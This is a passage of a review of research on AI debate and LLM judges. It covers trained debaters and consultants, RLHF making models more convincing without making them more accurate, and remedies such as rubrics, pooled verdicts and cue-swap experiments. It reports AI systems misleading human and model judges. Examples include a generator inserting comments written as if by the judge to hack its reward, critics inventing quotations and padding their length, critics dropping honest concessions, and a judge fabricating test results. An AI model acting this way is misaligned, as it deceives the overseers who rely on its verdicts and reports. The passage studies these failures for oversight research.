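Training changes the model itself, whereas selection only chooses among arguments the model already writes. Arnesen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on the same kind of reading questions. They first had it imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. They then had it debate itself, writing two alternative speeches at each turn, and trained it to be more likely to write the speech that left the judge more confident in the side it was arguing. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had trained on human verdicts, partly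 because the original model agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

In a tournament between versions of the debater from different stages of training, the earliest version won 31% of the time and the final version won 67%. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points, which is a small increase but very unlikely to be due to chance. An earlier attempt to train debaters had found no significant improvement. The judge's verdicts were the only reward, so the training never used the correct answers.

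The trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words. A consultant trained in the same way used 70% fewer quotes, though that figure varied so much that it was barely significant. By the end, 98% of what the consultant quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first. Debaters and consultants learned different habits from similar rewards, as we would expect if an opponent makes some habits less useful for winning.

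Arnesen and colleagues also had GPT-4o, which played no part in the training, judge the same models. Its verdicts on debaters at different stages had a correlation of 0.98 with the training judge's, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The researchers suggest that debaters had learned generally useful ways of arguing, while consultants had learned what happened to convince one particular judge. Debaters could still be relying on cues, though, because two LLM judges can share a bias, and a debater that exploits it will do well with both.

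The consultant's training did not measurably change the judge's accuracy, but this doesn't mean that it was harmless. The consultant persuaded the judge 36% of the time at first and about 50% at the end. If accuracy stayed near its average of 68%, the formulas above imply these changes (calculated here):

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts an honest consultant | 54% | 68% |
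| Judge accepts a dishonest consultant | 18% | 32% |

Honest and dishonest consultants both gained 14 points, so average accuracy didn't change, even though dishonest consultants succeeded almost twice as often as before.

The opponent's replies seemed to make little difference in this experiment, which counts against the ranking of cues above. Judges were right 77% of the time in debates and 75% when they read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. They were also as accurate after one round, before either side had replied, as after two. If these debaters rarely refuted each other effectively, an invented detail or an overconfident claim carried little risk. Quotes would still have been harder for the dishonest side to find, which may be why they became more common.

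### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied training without an opponent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and train the original model to score well on the reward model. Wen and colleagues applied RLHF to two models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered reading questions and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs.

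They used three rewards. For the reading questions, one reward model imitated human verdicts collected by Khan and colleagues, and the other was based on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, the reward was passing two simple tests, similar to how people had checked programs in a pilot study. People then had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. Unlike debate judges, those who judged answers could look at the text.

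| Training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong output accepted before training | Wrong output accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated verdicts on reading questions | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly more likely to be correct, but people approved their output more often because wrong output had become more convincing. The evaluators used the full three minutes on answers and spent slightly longer on programs than before training, so they had not become lazy.

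The changes in the arguments show how a cue can lose its validity. Before training, the model often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer, sometimes starting with one option and ending with the other, so an evaluator could sensibly treat consistency as a sign of a right answer. After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence looked more relevant. Similarly, people checking programs often began by looking for a few obvious kinds of mistake, and the trained model made fewer of those mistakes in programs that still didn't work.

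When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The likely cause of the misleading answers was therefore the gap between approval and truth, rather than training itself. The models had no opponent who could object to invented evidence, so the results don't show what would have happened with one. But they do show that training on human verdicts, including those collected for debate research, can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

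### Why rising accuracy is not enough

The results of Khan and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues invite an optimistic conclusion, which is that cues stay reliable when debaters compete to win. But accuracy can rise even while a cue loses all its validity. When two copies of a model debate each other, the judge's accuracy is the honest copy's win rate. In the Elo system, this depends only on how far the rating for correct answers, E_C, exceeds the rating for incorrect ones, E_I:

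accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_I − E_C)/400))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the honest side leads by 100 points before training, 40 because it sounds more confident and 60 because it has better evidence. The judge is right 64% of the time. Training teaches both sides to sound equally confident and to make better use of the story. The lead from confidence disappears, while the lead from evidence grows to 200 points. The judge's accuracy rises to 76%, even though confidence now has a validity of 50%.

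Rising accuracy shows that honest debaters gained more from training than dishonest ones, but not how. Arnesen and colleagues give a reason to think evidence was responsible. If repetition or unsupported claims persuade a judge equally well for either answer, rewarding them should not improve accuracy, so something else must have helped the honest side. This is plausible, especially given the increase in quotation. But repetition and unsupported claims could have spread at the same time without affecting accuracy.

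To learn whether training changes a cue's validity, researchers would need to count the cue separately for honest and dishonest debaters at every stage of training. The quote counts in Khan et al. and Arnesen et al. combine both sides. Honest debaters may have added most of the new quotes, which would have made the cue more valid, or both sides may have added equally many.

Engels and colleagues looked at general capability, measured by a model's Chatbot Arena rating, instead of training. On three of their four sets of questions, stronger models were better judges but not more successful debaters. On the fourth, which had yes-or-no questions, neither judges nor debaters improved much.

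Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' rating to stay flat as models became more capable, because a more capable model improves the arguments on both sides. They gave honest and dishonest debaters a single joint rating, as the judge's opponents. If stronger debaters had mostly improved the honest case, judges would have been right more often and the rating should have fallen. A rising rating would have meant that stronger debaters misled judges more. A flat rating could mean that nothing changed, or that cues became less valid while better evidence made up for it.

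These models had not learned to win debates, so their results are weak evidence of what a reward for winning would do. Chatbot Arena ratings also depend on which answers people like, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings measure intelligence imperfectly.

### What trained critics learned in 2026

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained much more capable debaters, using a model of about the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash in two roles. The generator attempted a hard math problem, and the critic argued that the solution was wrong. The critic was therefore on the honest side only when the solution was in fact wrong. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times. The generator's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic's was the remaining share.

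Software can check the answers to math problems, so Kenton and colleagues could track the judge's accuracy throughout training without using the answers as a reward. They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which, like r in the lens model, is a correlation, in this case between the judge's verdicts and the truth. A value of 1 means the judge is always right, and 0 means its verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

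When the generator was trained alone, its reward kept rising while the judge's correlation with the truth fell, and eventually its solutions got worse too. The generator had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

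With a critic, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same for much longer. The generator's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

This success depended on a word limit for the critic. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's verbosity bias. Since many of the solutions were right, the longer text often supported the wrong verdict. This is the clearest case so far in which training turned a judge's bias into a winning strategy, and it involved the cue that is easiest to copy. Kenton and colleagues think debate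 training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

Training also made the critic's concessions rare. Early on, it had often acknowledged that a solution was correct, which was useful information for the judge. Even with a prompt that instructed it to confirm correct solutions, the critic learned to attack them, because confirming a solution meant losing the reward. The concessions that Khan and colleagues saw in models assigned the wrong answer could disappear for the same reason.

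The critic also used more emphatic language and bold text when it had up to 150 words. This sometimes let it dominate the game, although the generator's accuracy remained stable. When the judge could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words, the critic mostly bluffed, often by inventing quotations from the solution, and easily swayed the judge. When Kenton and colleagues gave the generator a reply, it became emphatic and accusatory too, yet the judge seemed to pay more attention to the math and gave better verdicts. This fits the formula for validity, because emphatic language no longer favors either side when both use it.

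In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the right answers available. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts too noisy. Because persuading the judge of the truth was harder to learn than finding it in this test, a debater rewarded only for winning would have a reason to look for cues instead.

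Another 2026 study, by Wells and colleagues, found that accuracy and judge hacking rose together. According to Kenton and colleagues, a generator trained by debate solved more math problems, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results partly to the easier problems, which the untrained model could already solve and judge well.

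In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used selection in place of training, which takes more compute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 difficult questions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 replies to every critique. The researchers then calculated what would happen if each player picked its most successful option from a given number of drafts. With no critic, selecting the generator's most successful solutions raised its win rate on programming questions but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic largely prevented this, but selecting the critic's most effective critiques made no clear difference to accuracy.

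This last result is weak evidence that critics won't learn to exploit cues. Arcadia Alignment selected the best critique for each question separately, and it notes that full training may favor tactics that work on a judge regardless of the question. Most cues work this way. For example, writing more worked on almost every math problem for the critic without a word limit.

### Signs learned from poor liars

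A change of debater can also mislead judges, even without further training. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 87% of the time with dishonest GPT-4 consultants but only 60% with dishonest human consultants. Often the same people judged both, and they had learned some signs of dishonesty that worked for GPT-4, such as few or irrelevant quotes.

Suppose that a poor liar shows a telltale sign in 70% of consultancies, and that an honest consultant shows it by accident in 10% (invented figures). A judge who doesn't see the sign can be 75% sure that the consultant is honest (odds of 90 to 30). If a better liar shows the sign only 15% of the time, the judge can be only 51% sure (90 to 85). A judge who still relies on the old figure will be much too confident, and can't tell from the consultancy that the sign has stopped working.

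The comparison doesn't measure this effect exactly, because judges also treated the two kinds of consultant differently. They accepted honest GPT-4 consultants 74% of the time and dishonest ones 13% of the time. They accepted honest human consultants about 88% of the time (calculated here from the overall accuracy of 74%, assuming equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants) and dishonest ones 40% of the time. Judges were more suspicious of GPT-4 in general, which made them better at rejecting its lies and worse at accepting its honest arguments.

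Suspicion cannot explain the whole difference, though, because the human liars were also harder to tell from honest consultants. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 48 points for humans and 61 for GPT-4. Michael and colleagues think that GPT-4 may have lied badly partly because its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest. Training it to win would push it toward lying better.

The human debaters may not have been the hardest opponents either. Michael and colleagues warn that their participants may have missed strong dishonest strategies. Such strategies are hard to find by reading transcripts, because a reader would have to think of one and then guess whether it would have fooled the judge.

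They do expect one habit of judges to become more useful as debaters improve, which is ruling strongly against anyone caught in an obvious lie. Judges did this without being told to, and it sometimes led them to the wrong verdict, because honest debaters occasionally misread the story and at least one lied on purpose, thinking it would help. A more skilled honest debater would make fewer such mistakes, while a dishonest one who relied on a false claim would still risk being exposed by an opponent who knew the text.

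## Ways to make judges depend less on cues

Experimenters can limit some cues by restricting the debaters, for example with a word limit or a rule that they may only quote. They have also changed how judges work by training them, combining their verdicts, having them write down their standards in advance, and giving them a critic whose claims they could check. Most of these experiments measured judges' accuracy, not their reliance on cues, so they show only indirectly whether cues lost influence.

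### Checking what a critic claims

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate on 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and defended it. A second copy of the model, the critic, decided whether it agreed and argued for its view. In the comparison condition, the proposer had no critic. The weaker judge saw the whole problem and the solution, so it could check every claim if it made the effort, unlike a judge who cannot read the story being debated.

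The researchers scored judges by *macro-F1*. For right solutions, the F1 score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepted, FP the number of wrong ones it accepted, and FN the number of right ones it rejected. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for wrong solutions. If 80 of 100 solutions are right and a judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 80%. But its F1 is 0.89 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

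| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
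| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own. Debate clearly helped in the first three pairs, raising macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points. (The 7-point gain is for the first pair with a simpler judge prompt.) In these pairs, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that saw only the solution. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was present.

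Elasky and colleagues distinguish treating the critic's speech as a claim to verify from treating it as testimony. One programming problem was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected s only when s was below n. Without a critic, the judge tried the three sample inputs and one trivial case, then approved the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, which neither debater had tested, and found that the program built a tree with a total of 5 instead of rejecting the input.

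By contrast, the gpt-oss-20B judge rejected a similar objection, in which the critic correctly warned that a program failed when n was 0. The judge responded with a table of test results in which the program treated 0 as a special case and gave the right answer. The program contained no such special case, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

Judges who do not check a claim must still decide whether to believe it, and cues such as confidence and length can then matter more. This is an inference, because Elasky and colleagues did not vary any of these cues. Judges can also check much less in debates about hidden stories.

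### How the researchers measured checking

Elasky and colleagues measured how often judges checked claims by having Claude Opus fill in a questionnaire about each written verdict. A verdict counted as verified if the judge had traced the code, worked out the puzzle's rule from the examples, constructed a counterexample, or solved the problem independently and compared the results. Restating a debater's claim or deferring to the proposer and critic when they agreed counted as a shortcut.

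Claude Opus reviewed every puzzle transcript and, for the programming problems, a sample of about 20 transcripts for each of the four possible outcomes (a right or wrong solution that the judge accepted or rejected). No person checked its ratings, and the researchers added categories during the review without rechecking earlier transcripts. They therefore place more weight on large differences, such as the drop from 82% to 31%, than on the exact rates. The ratings also rely on the judges' own explanations, which may not show why they reached a verdict.

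Elasky and colleagues caution that their explanation is a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs. A measure unrelated to the benefit of debate would still rank the two pairs that debate did not help lowest one time in ten, since there are ten ways to choose two pairs out of five (calculated here). Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether a better critic or a judge who checked would have helped without the other.

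### Telling the judge to be skeptical

An obvious remedy is to instruct the judge to check. The original prompt for the programming problems told the judge to trace an example, treat the proposer's defense as biased, and reject a solution only if the judge could show an input on which the program failed.

When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 without a critic rose from 0.692 to 0.774, while its score in debates hardly changed (0.833 before, 0.847 after). About half of the original 14-point gain from debate had therefore come from a prompt that made the judge worse at working alone. The instruction to find a failing input may have encouraged the judge to invent one. In one debate, both debaters endorsed a correct program, but the judge rejected it for a supposed bug that the preceding line of code prevented.

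The same skeptical instructions lowered the gpt-oss-20B judge's score with and without a critic, partly because it gave more verdicts in a format the software could not read. Such instructions can help one judge and harm another, so developers would have to test them on the judge they plan to use.

Replacing the judge had a larger effect. With Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, macro-F1 without a critic rose from 0.692 to 0.805 under the original prompt, and the gain from debate shrank to 3.3 points. A judge that can evaluate solutions well on its own needs critics and cues less, but developers may not have such a judge for the strongest models.

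Elasky and colleagues also suggest having the judge compare how the two sides frame the problem and name the check that would best distinguish between them. In the debate about Oren, the judge might decide that the key question is what the agent said when he handed over the money. A long or confident speech that did not address that question would then count for little. The researchers have not tested this suggestion.

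### Training on answers or on reasoning

Khan and colleagues trained a GPT-3.5-Turbo judge on human debates. The judge improved when it was trained only on the correct answers, but got worse when it was trained to imitate the human judges' reasoning. Training on answers made it about as accurate as Claude 2.1 without this training. The researchers had removed the human judges' final comments from the transcripts because these often revealed which answer the judge favored.

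One hypothesis is that a model trained to imitate human judges' reasoning also learns to rely on their cues. For example, a model that learns to write that a debater seemed evasive may also learn to pick winners on that basis. But Khan and colleagues give a different explanation, which is that deliberation is difficult for language models and copying human reasoning keeps them from learning to do it efficiently. The human judges were also right in 84% of the debates, and the error analysis attributed only a few wrong verdicts to style, so most of their reasoning was probably sound. Researchers could test the hypothesis by measuring whether the model relied more on particular cues after this training than before.

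Judges that developers trained on preference data provide some indirect evidence. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six of these judges with the models they were trained from. Five became more consistent. For example, they more often gave the same verdict on two answers when their order was swapped. The sixth, JudgeLRM-3B, became less consistent, which Feng and colleagues attribute to biases in its training data. But the larger JudgeLRM-7B improved, so biased data cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect that smaller models more easily pick up accidental features of the data.

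A judge trained on correct answers doesn't learn to copy a person's reasons, but it can still learn to rely on cues. If the honest debater sounds more certain in 70% of the training debates, the judge can become more accurate by trusting certainty. It will then be easier to fool when dishonest debaters sound just as certain. Researchers could remove the benefit of trusting certainty by adding a copy of each debate to the training data, rewritten so that the other side sounds more certain but the correct answer stays the same.

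Khan and colleagues found that examples in the prompt could replace some of the training. Adding two to four debates with their correct answers made GPT-4-Turbo up to six percentage points more accurate, but did not help GPT-3.5-Turbo. Debates that human judges had got wrong worked no better than others, though the researchers had expected them to be especially useful. This suggests that GPT-4-Turbo may not have mainly needed to learn where human impressions fail.

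### Pooling verdicts

Another approach is to ask several judges. In Khan and colleagues' main human experiment, between four and eight people judged each question under each protocol, and the researchers calculated how accurate they would have been as a group. The best methods weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. If two judges favor A with 60% confidence each, and two others favor B with 90% and 70%, an ordinary vote is tied, but B wins the weighted vote by 160 to 120.

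Confidence-weighted majorities raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This is about what we would expect if judges made mistakes independently. If each of three judges is right 88% of the time, the majority is right with probability

0.88³ + 3 × 0.88² × 0.12 = 96%

because at least two of them have to be wrong for the group to be wrong. Pooling is therefore good at removing individual slips, such as a judge overlooking a quotation.

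A majority vote helps much less against a cue that influences every judge in the same way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a cue leads all judges to the wrong answer in 10% of debates, and that in the other 90% each judge is independently right 97.8% of the time. A single judge is still right 88% of the time overall, but a majority of three is right only about 90% of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise accuracy above 90%.

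The human results suggest that shared cues rarely misled whole groups in these debates. However, there were only 47 questions, so two percentage points is about one question. Khan and colleagues also do not know whether pooling mainly corrected the judges' mistakes or the honest debaters' mistakes. In the second case, one judge may have read a weak defense of the correct answer while others read better ones. Pooling would then have corrected errors unrelated to how judges weigh an argument.

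It is easy to ask an LLM judge for several verdicts, but they are less independent than verdicts from separate judges. Taking the majority of three GPT-4-Turbo verdicts reduced its error rate in debates by 19%, or about four percentage points, and further votes did not help. These figures imply that the error rate fell from about 21% to 17%. If the mistakes had been independent, three votes would have reduced it to about 11% (calculated here). In consultancy, pooling GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts slightly lowered its accuracy.

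Pooling human verdicts on consultancies did make them more accurate, perhaps for a different reason. Khan and colleagues randomly assigned which answer each consultant argued for, so the judges of one question could have heard arguments for both answers between them. As a group, they would then have had some of the benefits of a debate.

When Feng and colleagues combined three strong models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the panel scored only 2% to 7% lower on measures of inconsistency than its best member alone. For three weaker models, the reduction was 2% to 15%. A mixed panel might share fewer biases than repeated votes by one model, but models from different companies can still share a preference for length or formatting.

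Weighting verdicts by confidence also helps only if confident judges are right more often. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were. In debates without judge interaction, discarding verdicts with less than 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions, and judges answered 94% of those correctly. GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident, so its confidence would be a poorer guide to how much its vote should count. If a cue makes judges both more certain and more likely to choose the wrong answer, weighting gives the misled judges extra influence.

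### Writing a rubric first

A judge may apply different standards to different arguments, for example by rewarding detail in one pair of answers and brevity in the next. Feng and colleagues call this *situational preference*. To reduce it, they had LLM judges write one rubric per question, listing what a good answer should contain, and use it for every comparison of answers to that question.

A judge compared six answers to each of 650 questions, seeing all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. *Intra-pair instability*, the first of two measures of inconsistency, is the share of pairs whose two verdicts conflicted. The second, *weak total order violation*, is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, at least one of these preferences has to change.

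Rubrics reduced the first measure by 16.1% and the second by 11.0%. A 16.1% reduction would lower a judge's rate of conflicting verdicts from 40% of pairs to about 34%. Because order is itself a cue, the first result is some evidence that judges relied less on cues, but the measure also includes random changes in a judge's verdicts.

Contradictory verdicts prove that a judge has made at least some errors, but consistent verdicts can also be wrong. A judge that always chose the longest answer would get a perfect score of zero on both measures (if no two answers were equally long), even if the longest answer was no more likely to be right.

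Feng and colleagues argue that consistency is still a useful stand-in for accuracy. Across 13 models, their measures correlated with error rates on two other tests at 0.79 to 0.89. Models with consistent verdicts also tend to be accurate, probably in part because more capable models are better at both. These correlations do not show that a given judge becomes more accurate when a rubric makes it more consistent.

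A rubric's effect on cues would depend on what it contains. Scoring debaters on "plenty of quotations" would make a judge count quotes more reliably, while including the question of what Oren received the money for would direct the judge's attention to the evidence. Neither debater can influence the rubric if the judge writes it before reading the debate. But a judge who has not read the story may not know what to include, and could leave out the failed gear light because no one has mentioned it yet.

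### Swapping a cue between the debaters

Researchers could test all of these methods by changing which debater shows a cue while keeping the content of both arguments the same. Several studies have done something similar with ordinary answers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) rewrote the better of two responses to weaken or remove a superficial feature and added that feature to the worse one, preserving the rest of each response as far as possible. A judge who relies on the feature will tend to switch to the worse response.

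The difficult part is changing a cue without changing the content. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes two methods. For some cues, the researchers left the answer unchanged and attached a note, such as a claim that 96% or only 19% of previous reviewers had rated the answer highly. For length, tone and appeals to authority, they had a language model rewrite the answer. A human evaluation found no measurable change in perceived quality, but the evaluators could have missed small changes in meaning.

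Soumik tested how much formatting alone sways LLM judges by showing them the same answer in plain prose and in markdown, a simple format for headings, lists and bold text. On the scale from −1 to 1 that he used for padded answers, four of the five judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76 in favor of markdown, while GPT-4o scored 0.10. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. The four LLM judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of those pairs, so better readability probably does not explain their preference.

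For a debate, a researcher could start with 200 pairs of opening statements and write two versions of each pair. In version H, only the honest debater sounds certain, and in version D, only the dishonest one does. Opening statements are the easiest to use because they contain no replies to the opponent's original wording. Different people would judge the two versions, or an LLM judge would see each in a separate session. Here are some invented results:

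| | Honest side wins in version D | Dishonest side wins in version D |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side wins in version H | 132 debates | 38 debates |
| Dishonest side wins in version H | 8 debates | 22 debates |

The verdict changed in 46 debates, or 23%. It followed the cue in 38 of them and went the other way in 8. The honest side won 170 debates when it sounded certain and 140 when its opponent did, so swapping the cue lowered the judge's accuracy from 85% to 70%.

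Some verdicts would have changed anyway, because two people can disagree about the same text and an LLM judge can contradict itself. The researcher therefore has to collect two verdicts on the same version too. If 16 of 200 changed there, about 30 of the 46 changes would be due to the cue. This matches the difference between 38 and 8, since random changes should go in each direction about equally often. McNemar's test compares the two directions:

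(38 − 8)² / (38 + 8) = 19.6

If the cue had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. With four changes toward the cue and one away from it, the value would be 1.8, so a small test could easily miss a real effect.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* applies a similar correction for chance to ordinary answers. Across twelve tests, altering a cue changed an average of 14.0 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7 more for GPT-4o. The median for LLM judges from 2026 was 9.7, so cues still affect newer models. In some tests, the 2026 judges became less likely to choose the response with the cue. Counting changed verdicts without recording their direction would not distinguish judges that reward a cue from judges that penalize it.

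A researcher could run the swap before and after training a judge or giving it a rubric. If verdict changes toward the cue fell from 38 to 20 while those away from it stayed at 8, the net effect would fall from 15 percentage points to 6. But a judge that always chose the first answer would show no effect of confidence, so the researcher should also remove the decisive evidence, such as the line about Oren's "flying pay", while keeping the cue fixed. A judge that relies on content should then change its verdict more often, or at least become less sure.
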